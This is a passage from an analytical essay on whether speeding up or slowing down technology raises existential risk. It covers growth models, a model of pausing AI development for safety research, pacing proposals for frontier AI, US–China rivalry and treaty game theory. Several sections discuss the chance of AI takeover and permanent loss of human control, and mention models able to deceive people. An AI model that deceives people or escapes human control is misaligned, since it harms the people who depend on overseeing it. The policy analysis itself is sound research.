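The simulation's result depends heavily on this. Suppose the hazard rate still starts at 0.1% a year and rises by 2% a year with technology, but an international system of controls ends the danger in 25 years, however fast technology moves. Without the ten-year leap, the chance of catastrophe before then is 3.2%. With it, the hazard in each of those years is 22% higher, and the chance is 3.9%. The leap therefore lowers the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points, instead of raising it by the same amount as in the original simulation.

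Unlike the second factor, real institutions don't keep improving forever by themselves. Technology also helps them. Cheap genetic sequencing, for example, makes an inspector's job easier. But technology does little to speed up treaty negotiations.

A fairly simple way to separate the two cases is to hold fixed the institutions the world will have in a given future year and consider whether more advanced technology would make that year more or less dangerous. Acceleration raises total risk if the answer is "more dangerous" for every year, and lowers it if the answer is always "less dangerous". The answer probably differs between years and between technologies, so finding the overall effect requires adding up the increases and decreases in risk.

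### When the danger lies in the progress itself

All of this concerns state risk. In 2016, the economist Charles Jones published a model of step risk, in which developing each new technology carries some chance of killing everyone. He compared it to Russian roulette. Ten experiments with a 1% risk each leave about a 90% chance of survival whether they take a year or a century, so the only way to lower the risk is to run fewer of them. When γ is above 1, Jones's planner eventually stops experimenting, because further consumption is no longer worth the risk of another experiment.

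Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise this by making the yearly hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard per year by 2^ζ and halves the number of years, so it multiplies the total by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, the total stays the same, as in Jones's model. If ζ is 2, the total doubles, which might be realistic if researchers working slowly would learn from each experiment how to make the next one safer. If ζ is 0.5, the total falls by 29%.

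Most real progress involves both kinds of risk. Let g be the speed of progress compared with today, and take ζ to be 2. If some stretch of progress carries a state hazard of s and a step hazard of c at today's speed, then at speed g

H = s / g + c × g

H is lowest when g is √(s/c). If s is 0.10 and c is 0.025, the safest speed is twice today's, and moving to it lowers H from 0.125 to 0.10. If the two values are swapped, the safest speed is half of today's, and moving to it lowers H by the same amount.

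According to the general result in the newer version of the paper, the safest growth rate may be finite, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk. This rules out a permanent halt but not a slowdown, because the safest rate could still be far below today's. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, nevertheless quotes the result as a strong case against slowing down.

The case for speed looks much stronger when policy responds. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once people have begun to make sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is less than 1 + β/(γ − 1). With the simulation's values that limit is 5, so a brief acceleration would lower total risk even if the yearly step hazard rose almost as steeply as the fifth power of speed. This is because faster progress makes the planner stricter, and one sacrifice protects against every experiment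 under way at the time. Halving the risk of two experiments takes two periods of reduced consumption if they happen one after the other, but only one if they happen together.

This is a fair description of monitoring sewage for new pathogens, which costs the same however many laboratories are working, but not of protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy. The planner also tightens policy just as technology speeds up, which one would not expect a real government to do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner claim only that policy can change the conditions under which acceleration helps, and they think other plausible models would probably give less favourable results.

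### Whether this is a time of perils

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that the time-of-perils hypothesis lacks good support. According to *Summary*, a forum digest of one of his papers, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for it but objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version attributes risk to consumption, when the most worrying risks probably come from technology. For example, people could consume less and still be just as able to design a virus.

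Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that this criticism does not apply to their current model. In that model, technology raises the hazard directly, and the sacrifices include bans on using it. This answers the objection as Thorstad made it, but the model still assumes that β is larger than α, so that safety always remains affordable. If dangerous pathogens became easy to make in any kitchen, the cost of controlling them could rise faster than income, and then no amount of growth would bring the hazard down.

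In one scenario of *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner cannot buy safety. AI makes the economy grow faster, and the hazard of extinction rises with consumption. If the planner's utility curve has a γ above 1, the planner tolerates very little of this risk, however fast the growth, and refuses the technology. This is the same preference that leads Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner to spend on safety.

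If Thorstad is right and the hazard never falls, the chance of surviving forever is zero at any speed of progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore see no long-term case for slowing down in that world either. But speed can still affect how long civilization lasts. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a forum post on the earlier model, raises the possibility that civilization lasts 10,000 years instead of a billion. At a constant hazard of 0.01% a year, the average wait for a catastrophe is 10,000 years, and at 0.1% it is 1,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that when γ is below 1, an acceleration can shorten the life of civilization by taking it quickly from a low hazard to a permanently higher one.

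Doubts about the time of perils are therefore a good reason for caution for people who care about the next few thousand years, but a weaker one for people who care only about whether humanity lasts indefinitely.

### Policy that does too little and policy that comes too late

The model's planner chooses policy optimally, but actual governments may not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that current policy is far from optimal, even for people who discount the future in the usual way.

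The history of pollution suggests the same worry. Since 1970, American emissions of sulphur dioxide, which harms people near its source, have fallen by more than 90%. Global carbon dioxide emissions have more than doubled in that time, even though the world has become much richer. Catastrophic risk is like carbon dioxide because most of the benefit of reducing either goes to people in other countries and people not yet born.

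By a rough calculation, if policymakers count only a tenth of the future's value, the hazard in the simulation keeps rising for about 80 years longer and peaks at around 0.9% a year instead of just under 0.2%. The chance of lasting survival drops from 65% to about 10%.

The case for speed would still hold if governments did too little about safety at every level of wealth but did more as they got richer. The hazard would still depend only on the level of technology, and moving faster would still shorten the time spent at each level. The conclusion reverses when policy is late. A government that needs 20 years to write and enforce a rule, however fast technology moves, fits the counterexample, because each acceleration leaves it further behind. Critics who say only that governments undervalue safety have shown that the world is more dangerous than the model implies, but they have not yet given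 a reason to slow down.

Rivalry between states is harder to reconcile with this argument. In a discussion of the 2019 draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter endorses Shulman's objection that fear of rivals can drive states to develop dangerous technology however rich their people are. A rich country may care very little about another 1% of consumption but still care a great deal about losing a war. If weapons programmes are the main source of danger, wealth gives states more money to spend on them as well as more reason to be careful.

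*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft student thesis, offers a partial reply. If competitors race because winning would make them richer, they stop once they are rich enough. But they may still spend less on safety than a planner would. The results are better when they trust each other or when one has a large lead. Two simple models are not enough to establish how real states behave, and the assumption that competitors race to increase their consumption does not fit a race for military advantage.

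The same commenter asks why the draft's graphs cover hundreds of years, when discussions of AI risk mostly concern the next 20 to 100. Growth of 2% a year makes people 49% richer after 20 years. With γ at 1.5, that would justify lowering the hazard by only about 18%, even if all the extra income went into consumption. So if the main danger arrives within two decades, the wealth effect will still be small, unless AI itself makes growth much faster.

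*Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* is a critical review of the earlier paper, written with Trammell's input. It finds some common objections weak and some less common ones strong, and advises readers not to change their views much. The newer model is better, but the advice still seems right for anyone choosing a policy for the next ten years.

### Acceleration is never evenly spread

Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that the result in their first model applies only to "a perfectly balanced acceleration" of everything that affects the hazard rate. Nobody knows how to produce such an acceleration. A tax credit for research helps the firms that claim it, and a better AI model speeds up programming more than clinical trials, which still have to wait to see whether patients fall ill. If AI helps people design pathogens ten years sooner but develop vaccines only two years sooner, it changes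 the order in which technologies arrive as well as their speed.

Protective technologies may also speed up the most. If AI sped up vaccine design but not the difficult laboratory work of making a weapon, uneven acceleration would be better than balanced acceleration. The model can't show which is more likely, since it has only one measure of technology.

*AI acceleration*, a newsletter that welcomed the paper, argues that if developing AI takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to the risks. This holds for state risk but not for step risk. If developers use the years between steps to learn how to control the systems, taking 20 years may be much safer.

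Gan's model of AI includes this kind of learning as a stock of safety knowledge that takes months of work to build and lowers both state and step hazard for every later system. In this model, a delay used for safety research can reduce total risk.

The newsletter ends with a warning that slowing AI may be the greatest risk of all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't go that far. They write that their paper is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from strict regulation arriving sooner. Their analysis is also much more about broad slowdowns, such as a long recession or a general cut in research, than about limits on one dangerous field.

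Similar models can also support giving safety more weight than faster growth, other things being equal. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) supports this priority by noting that in standard growth models, societies care more about safety as they grow richer. It proposes directing effort towards goals other than acceleration, without slowing science down.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves advise supporting measures against existential risk when they are well targeted and do little to slow general progress. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would probably qualify, because it obstructs people who want to build a pathogen and barely delays anyone else. A pause on frontier AI is harder to judge by that standard. It targets one technology, but it would also slow research in every other field if AI is about to speed that research up.

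## The argument for slowing down to gain time

A slower pace leaves humanity exposed to existing dangers for longer. People who favour one anyway believe that the next dangerous technology will do less harm if it arrives later. Their argument depends on three claims:

- Some preparation takes a certain number of years, however fast technology moves.
- That preparation makes the next dangerous step safer.
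- People would use the added time to prepare.

An invented example shows what happens if one of the claims is false. Suppose a dangerous technology is 20 years away at the present pace and 10 years away at double speed. Introducing it carries a 10% chance of catastrophe if nobody has prepared, and 15 years of work on tests and inspections would steadily lower that chance to 2%. The background risk of catastrophe is 0.2% a year until the technology arrives, and there is no further risk after its introduction.

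| | Total risk at the present pace | Total risk at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation takes 15 years at any speed | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| Preparation speeds up with technology | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| Nobody prepares | 13.5% | 11.8% |

The slower world is safer only in the first row, and only slightly. The difference is larger when preparation matters more. If the technology carried a 30% risk without preparation, the figures in the first row would be 5.8% and 13.1%.

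Some preparation takes calendar time. In 2022 the US Congress passed a law requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Computers got much better in that time, but that did not help officials and companies agree on a definition.

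### Bostrom's lever

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a lever that changes the speed of large-scale developments, such as new technologies and political systems, without changing the pace of everyday life. If someone pulled it towards "slow", people would still work, argue and raise children as quickly as they do now, but they would see fewer big changes in a lifetime.

State risk is a reason to develop technology faster, provided that humanity has a realistic chance of reaching a safer era. But Bostrom thought the state risk was low. He considered an existential catastrophe very unlikely if technology stayed at its 2014 level for a decade. A ten-year delay would therefore add little risk, and might allow much better preparation for later steps. He concluded that the speed of development matters mainly because it affects how well prepared humanity is when those steps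 come.

He thought extra years would help more with some dangers than with others. One of his examples is a future weapon that would give any later war a one-in-ten chance of ending in existential catastrophe. To prepare for it, countries would have to learn to avoid war, as the members of the European Union did after fighting each other for centuries. This may take decades of experience, and being cleverer might not speed it up much. Controlling a superintelligent AI seemed different to him because it called for foresight and theoretical insight, and he found it less clear how more historical experience would help with that.

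Work on AI now looks more like learning from experience than Bostrom expected. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, describes current models in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as a "gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. Studying them to learn about later dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

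If he is right, a year of delay is more useful once researchers have informative models to study. This complicates the case for slowing down, because doing so also postpones the models they most need to examine.

### A century of technology in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider the opposite case, in which technological progress speeds up sharply. They estimate that the research effort AI can supply is growing about 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% a year for human researchers. Once AI contributes as much research effort as people do, they expect it to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

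To show what that might be like, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

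If people sped up as well, the same events would simply happen faster. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect several things to lag behind:

- People's thinking, learning and conversations would stay at about their present speed, though AI advisers might help.
- Many political institutions work to fixed schedules, such as an election every four years.
- Drug development and particle physics need slow or expensive experiments, so they would speed up less than mathematics or computer science.
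- Institutions often learn from their mistakes over a human lifetime, which would be far too slow.

They compare the result to a century of normal technological change in which everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes the same point with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

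Governments took 3 to 13 years from the start of serious effort to agree on the text of each treaty discussed earlier. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, that period would bring 30 to 130 years' worth of new technology at today's pace. A weapon could be obsolete by the time governments signed a treaty regulating it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly advise people to prepare now, which is not the same as slowing down. They do not claim that the fast decade would be worse than normal progress. Their evidence supports the claim that some preparation takes calendar time even when technology speeds up, but it does not settle whether anyone should delay AI to allow for it.

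MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider which preparations could wait until better AI is available to help. They disagree with the common view that superintelligent AI will solve every other problem if developers can make it do what people want. Some dangers will come before such an AI does, they argue, and some solutions are possible only beforehand. For example, countries and companies may agree to share power while none of them knows who will lead, but the eventual leader will have much less reason to agree. Improving slow institutions also has to start early because it takes so long. They would also act early to remove rules that keep governments from using advanced AI, and to spread data centres across several democratic countries so that no one can easily control them all.

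By the same reasoning, a task can wait if the danger arises after trustworthy AI is available and AI could then do the work quickly. Much technical research fits this description. For example, nobody needs to design a sensor today for a weapon that does not exist yet if AI could design the sensor within weeks of the weapon becoming possible. But building the sensors and persuading countries to install them could still take years. Slowing down therefore seems most useful for agreements, laws and organisations, and for the research needed to make AI trustworthy enough to take over the rest.

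### How much safety a limited delay can buy

In a November 2026 working paper, Gan tries to calculate whether a limited delay would be enough. He considers a regulator who imposes two limits on AI development. A *risk ceiling* limits the monthly hazard of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. A *development deadline* requires each level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Without a deadline, a foreign rival might take the lead.

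In the model, an AI company divides its computing power between paying customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. The monthly hazard rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model and Ḟ is how fast it improves. The function h gives the state hazard of having a model that capable, and k gives the step hazard of each further improvement. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard from the current model and from every later one, so early research keeps its value.

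The inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. As an example, the group supposes that AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly all mental work. In this example, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that time would be 75%, and careful regulation could cut it to about 40%.

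Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start, with the usual amount of safety research. For the risk to fall from 75% to 40%, each month of that research has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard, a figure he calls the fitted productivity. Nobody knows the true productivity, and the regulator has to set the rules before finding out.

The arithmetic then goes as follows:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. The ceiling is about 0.049 a month for three companies together, so the hazard is about 57 times too high.
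2. Dividing it by 57 takes about 5.8 halvings, because 2^5.8 is about 57.
3. With all computing power devoted to safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months. All 5.8 take 17.2 months (before rounding).
4. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so 30 months are available.
5. If safety research is less productive than the fitted value, the halvings take proportionally longer. They use up all 30 months when productivity is 17.2 / 30, or about 0.57 of the fitted value.

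Below 0.57, no rule can satisfy both limits. Even this figure is optimistic, because it assumes the company spends all 30 months on safety research and still develops the stronger models.

Gan also describes a rule that does work if safety research is productive enough. The company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then develops its models as it would have at full speed, but a year later. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research.

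| Productivity of safety research (fitted value = 1) | Can the regulator keep both limits? |
|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No |
| From 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown |
| 0.69 or higher | Yes, by doing a year of safety research first |

At 0.69, this rule leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers get no service for the first 30 months, and the loss over five years is 13% of the value of the company's services. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least the fitted value, about seven and a half months of safety research at the start would be enough, and the five-year loss would be 4.1%.

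These percentages show what the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, not how large the danger really is. Other forecasters put the risk much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that gave a 25% chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians between 5% and 10%.

Gan points out that a lower starting risk would not change the thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69, but this is only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. A regulator who was much less worried than the AI Futures Project but kept the same ceiling could stay within both limits with a far shorter delay. If the full-speed risk were 5% and safety research were as productive as before, the final model's risk would need to be halved only about once, which takes about three months.

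### Exposure during the delay

An obvious objection is that waiting adds exposure. In Gan's model, a month's pause lowers the cumulative hazard by about

m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is all the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of a month spent standing still. (The stopping rule given earlier rests on the same comparison.) At the start of the 18 months, with the usual amount of safety research, this comes to 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The added exposure is therefore tiny compared with the gain.

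By about month 16, the value of a pause is negative, because the current model is already dangerous and new knowledge can reduce little of the remaining hazard. Three-quarters of the danger in the scenario falls in the last three months, so a government that waited for clear signs of danger might pause too late for it to help.

The AI Futures Project thinks that extra time is more valuable later, because more capable AI can help with safety research and governance. Gan tests a version of this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete. A 12-month pause then works best if it begins around month 9, lowering the risk by 47.9 percentage points. Pausing at the very start lowers it by 44.8 points, so a government that is unsure when to pause would lose little by doing it early, as long as the pause can happen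 only once and Gan's other assumptions hold.

The exposure objection is right if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a permanent limit on the computing power companies devote to stronger models raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Banning companies from using their newest models for AI research raises it by 16.8 points, because the ban slows progress most near the end, when each additional month is most dangerous.

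### When the slow part is an institution

The safety knowledge in Gan's model is technical, so a company can produce it faster by using more computing power, although 20 times as much computing power yields only 2.7 times as much learning. A company cannot speed up legislation in this way.

Suppose institutions reduced the hazard at the same monthly rate as the usual amount of safety research does, and more computing power could not speed them up. Each halving would then take about 8 months, and the necessary 5.8 halvings would take 47 months. With only 30 months available, no rule could stay within both limits, even at the fitted productivity. The ceiling would have to be higher, the delay longer or the start earlier.

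Institutions such as treaties also tend to provide their protection all at once, whereas research may be useful even when half finished. If a law takes 18 months to pass, a 12-month pause that ends before the vote adds exposure and gains almost nothing. Even if the law passes, it may not be enough to protect people. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal that would make AI companies submit new models to an American government agency for testing before release. The agency could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the testing ran past a deadline. The rule would therefore protect people only to the extent that the agency had the staff and tools to keep up.

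On the other hand, legislators and other institutions can start preparing before the dangerous period begins. Gan measures time from the point when AI can fully automate software engineering. Members of the AI Futures Project give median forecasts for this between 2027 and 2030. A year of preparation before then is as useful as a year gained by delay, without adding exposure to the risk.

Winter and Bullock (2026) take a similar view in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to build up their ability to regulate AI now but avoid overregulating it in the short term, and they argue that some policies would lower the risk without significantly slowing innovation. That is a good reason to prepare before slowing down, and if the preparation were certain to be ready in time, slowing down might be unnecessary. The cyber-reporting law makes it hard to be confident of that, because it covered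 a fairly familiar problem and four years were still not enough to settle a definition.

The length of delay needed depends on what kind of oversight people want to set up. A country could probably appoint auditors or give an existing agency new powers within a year. After the Chernobyl accident, governments took five months to agree on a warning system through an existing agency. A new treaty with inspections would take much longer, judging by earlier ones. If a single country can delay for only a year, it should probably use the time for safety research and domestic rules.

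### Rivals who do not slow down

The 12-month limit comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate of the United States' lead over China. The group thinks China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States. If China came close, the United States could speed up again.

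The group adds that racing may not preserve the lead. American companies cannot yet protect their systems against theft by a foreign state, so China might steal very advanced AI soon after they build it. A slower pace might give the companies time to improve their security, which could give the United States a larger lead when it matters most.

This is a reasonable answer to the fear that any slowdown means losing, but it assumes that American officials would know how close China was. If they overestimated the lead by six months, they would have only half of the year they were counting on. The answer also works only for whoever is ahead, which excludes China and the second-placed company in either country.

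An agreement that included the rival would remove much of the pressure. The AI Futures Project thinks that one country acting alone could gain a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades. That would be long enough to build most of the institutions discussed above. But the agreement is also an institution that takes a long time to build. A country might have to use the year it gained alone to negotiate a longer delay, with no guarantee of success.

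Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown Amodei proposed in September 2026 because "whoever wins AI wins". China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's conditions may have contributed to China's response. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to pair a slowdown with restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that China cannot overtake the United States and its allies. Those restrictions protect the American lead, and so the time available for a slowdown, but they also make the offer less attractive to China. The two governments have since begun a dialogue on AI, though it includes no limits on development.

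### Rapid progress after a pause ends

If chip factories kept working during a pause on AI development, companies would have much more computing power when the pause ended and could move ahead very quickly. *Superintelligence* raises a similar worry about progress in hardware. According to the notes in *Superintelligence 27*, plentiful hardware would leave less time to respond to a rapidly improving AI and would help small projects compete, which are less likely to be careful. The AI Futures Project worries most about such a rapid advance after an international agreement breaks down, since the agreement could leave years of accumulated computing power unused.

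In Gan's model, a company that pauses for 12 months at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing. The wait adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but the company then has more computing power, so it passes through the dangerous levels of capability faster and avoids 0.201 of hazard. If the pause begins after about month 13, it raises the risk instead.

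Like Jones's model of step risk, this one assumes that an improvement in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. If hurried steps are more dangerous, rapid progress after a pause could cancel the pause's benefit or even increase the overall risk. The result also doesn't account for the effect on institutions. An inspector who had a month to examine each new AI model before the pause might have only a week afterwards.

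A government could deal with this by continuing to limit the pace after the pause. Gan's rule of a year of safety research followed by development at the original speed does this, because the company then uses only an eighth of its computing power for development. But someone has to enforce that limit when the company is most tempted to break it. That difficulty is one reason to prefer a moderate limit that companies can accept for years over a complete halt that ends on a fixed date.

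### What people would do with the time

The argument for slowing down assumes that somebody uses the delay. One form of preparation is developing the means to slow down. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the AI Futures Project, it asked the American government to support international work on the technical tools and forms of governance that countries would need to control the speed of automated AI development.

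A week later, the AI Futures Project published four options, roughly in order of difficulty:

- A temporary halt would stop all improvement of the most capable models. For example, companies might have to use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Companies could have to reserve minimum shares of their computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research.
- Companies could have to use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
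- Independent assessors could estimate the risk from each company, and the government could require it to stay below a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month.

Ways of slowing down differ greatly in how well they use the time. In Gan's model, if all computing power serves customers during a pause, learning about safety slows to half its normal rate. If the power normally used to develop stronger models goes to safety research instead, the rate more than doubles. A government that only stops development would therefore get less than a quarter of the safety knowledge it could have gained from the same delay by also redirecting that power to safety research.

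Companies might also relabel ordinary research as safety research. The two are hard to tell apart because many projects contribute to both. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish the results of the reserved safety research and most of the code. A company that used the reserved computing power to improve its models would then help its competitors. The group admits that publishing could make the safety research less useful, since companies would not want to test their most advanced methods in public. It suggests reserving about 5% of computing power at first and raising the share if the arrangement works.

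Amodei would use the extra time mostly for technical work. The Indian Express lists better day-to-day operations, alignment (making AI act as people intend), interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), and more testing. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also mentions more time for public debate, but gives it much less space.

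In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes legislation on risk assessments, testing, audits, and embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with the same kind of access as employees. The legislation would also address the pace of development, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

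There is some evidence that companies will do what they have promised. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September and had begun working with them by November. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. These are real steps towards verification, but they took only a few weeks to begin and did not depend on a slowdown, so they are little evidence of whether companies would use a year of delay well.

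Outlook India also reports Elon Musk's remark that research was unlikely to slow down, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would give outsiders some time, for instance to repair software before a model that can attack it becomes widely available. But it would not make training the model any safer, and the company could still use the model internally to build the next one.

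In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi doubts that the planned work would be enough. He reads Amodei as believing that careful operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. Zvi thinks even the highest standards Anthropic is aiming for are "woefully inadequate", and that the company has only sometimes made sacrifices to do the right thing. If he is right about the standards, companies could work hard throughout the delay and still not lower the risk by much.

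The nanotechnology reasoning described earlier included Drexler's argument that work should start at once because nobody prepares seriously until a large project is under way. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends III*, quotes a version from *Superintelligence* that applies to any feared technology. On this view, slowing down before a large project exists would only waste time.

This argument may have been a good reason to start AI research early, but it gives little reason to hurry now. The large projects exist, and the letter and the proposals suggest that many people take the danger seriously. If preparation begins only once both are true, the years after that are the ones worth extending. Haggstrom himself thought that overall speed mattered less than the ratio of progress on AI to progress on controlling it. By that measure, a slowdown helps only if work on control continues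 while work on capability slows.

A government could try to make companies use the delay by granting it in stages and ending it if they had not used the time. But a company that wanted to resume development could then waste the time on purpose. A limit on assessed risk gives companies the opposite incentive, because a company can go faster only after persuading the assessors that its systems have become safer. The AI Futures Project expects companies to put pressure on the assessors. It also warns that a limit on near-term risk might not encourage research that takes years to produce results, so governments would probably have to fund some of that research themselves.

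## How technology and coordination strengthen or weaken each other

Two remedies are substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. By the arithmetic used so far, vaccines and laboratory controls are substitutes. A vaccine programme that is 40% effective reduces a cumulative hazard of 0.2 by 0.08. If laboratory controls have already removed 60% of the hazard, the same programme reduces it by only 0.032.

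In this sum, each remedy's effectiveness is fixed, but one remedy can change how well the other works. Cheap sensors may let inspectors monitor laboratories they could never visit. But governments that expect a vaccine may lose interest in inspections.

### Why a cheaper technology may not sustain a treaty

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, studied one such interaction in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006). He asked whether countries would do better with a treaty on developing and adopting a new clean technology than with one on cutting emissions. He concluded that in general they would not. A simple version of his model appears in Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009), in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?*

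Each country that adopts the technology gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. Adoption costs the adopter c. If k countries adopt, each adopter gains k − c and each non-adopter gains k. A country acting alone will adopt only if c is below 1. Otherwise, several countries have to agree to adopt together, and the agreement is worthwhile for its members only if k is at least c.

Suppose ten countries have already paid for the research. Adoption costs a country 3.5 and gives every country, including those outside the treaty, a benefit of 1. If all ten adopted, each would gain 6.5. But a country that left the treaty while the other nine adopted would gain 9, so countries keep leaving until only four remain. If one of those four left, the other three would each lose 0.5 by adopting, so they would stop too. The leaver would then get nothing, instead of the 0.5 it had as a member.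 The treaty is therefore stable with four members, though it achieves much less than full adoption would.

| Cost of adoption | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain to all ten countries | Total gain if all adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 6 | 27 | 45 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 0.9 | No treaty needed | 91 | 91 |

When a technology gets cheaper, fewer countries join the treaty, because a smaller group can profit from adopting it without the rest. In this example, the total gain also falls, until the cost drops below 1 and every country adopts the technology for its own benefit. Research that makes a technology much cheaper, but not cheap enough for countries to adopt it on their own, may therefore do little for cooperation.

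This depends on the assumption that when a country leaves, the remaining members carry on as long as they still benefit from doing so. In some other models, the whole agreement collapses when one country leaves, and then even a treaty that includes every country can be stable. Hoel and de Zeeuw think that members carrying on is closer to how environmental treaties work now.

Another reason they are more hopeful than Barrett is that more research lowers the cost of adoption in their model, while in his the cost is fixed. If ten countries can bring the cost down to 1 by spending no more than 90 in total, they can each pay an equal share and all adopt without a treaty. If one country paid less, the technology would be too expensive for anyone to adopt, and that country would lose its own benefit. A large coalition can then form to improve on this result by adjusting the research budget. If the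 necessary budget is above 90, Barrett's pessimistic result holds. It also remains possible that no country pays, since none wants to pay alone.

### Technologies that reward joining

Barrett allowed one exception, for technologies with increasing returns, meaning that each adoption makes the technology cheaper or more useful for the next adopter. For example, an electric car is more useful where demand from earlier buyers has already led to charging stations. Once enough countries have adopted such a technology, the rest may want to join for their own sake.

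*Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2015) turns this into an experiment with groups of five. In an ordinary cooperation game, everyone benefits from each contribution, whether or not they contribute. In a "tipping" game, only contributors benefit, but contributing costs more. The table gives one player's payoff in the harder version of the tipping game.

| Other players who contribute | Ordinary game: contribute | Ordinary game: hold back | Tipping game: contribute | Tipping game: hold back |
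|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 13 | 8 | 5 |

In the ordinary game, a player always gets 3 more by holding back. In the tipping game, a player gets more by contributing once three of the other four contribute. Full cooperation is worth only 8 in the tipping game, instead of 10, but nobody has a reason to abandon it.

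Each group voted four times on which game to play and played five rounds after each vote. Whenever a group chose the tipping game, all its members contributed. But only half the groups moved to the version shown in the table. The others stayed in the ordinary game and earned less. These groups had cooperated unusually well in the ordinary game, which made them less willing to switch. When full cooperation in the tipping game was also worth 10, every group soon moved to it.

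Cooperation is much easier in the tipping game than in most real problems, because players who hold back get nothing from the others' efforts. Countries that keep burning coal still benefit if their neighbours stop. If players who held back received half the benefit that contributors do, they would earn 9 when the other four contributed but only 8 by joining them, so the tipping point would disappear.

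Treaties can create such a reward where the technology doesn't provide it. The Montreal Protocol did this through trade restrictions that made it costly for countries to stay out. Barrett and Dannenberg's other example is MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, which set equipment standards for oil tankers. As more ports required tankers to meet the standards, those that didn't could call at fewer places.

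The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set emission limits for rich countries but offered no comparable reward for joining. In lecture slides, Barrett (2022) cites an estimate that it cut those countries' domestic emissions by 7% but had at best no effect on world emissions once trade is counted. He also cites an estimate that the Montreal Protocol reduced greenhouse gases by four times as much as Kyoto had aimed to. But the Montreal Protocol dealt with an easier problem, so treaty design probably explains only part of the difference.

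### Knowing where the danger begins

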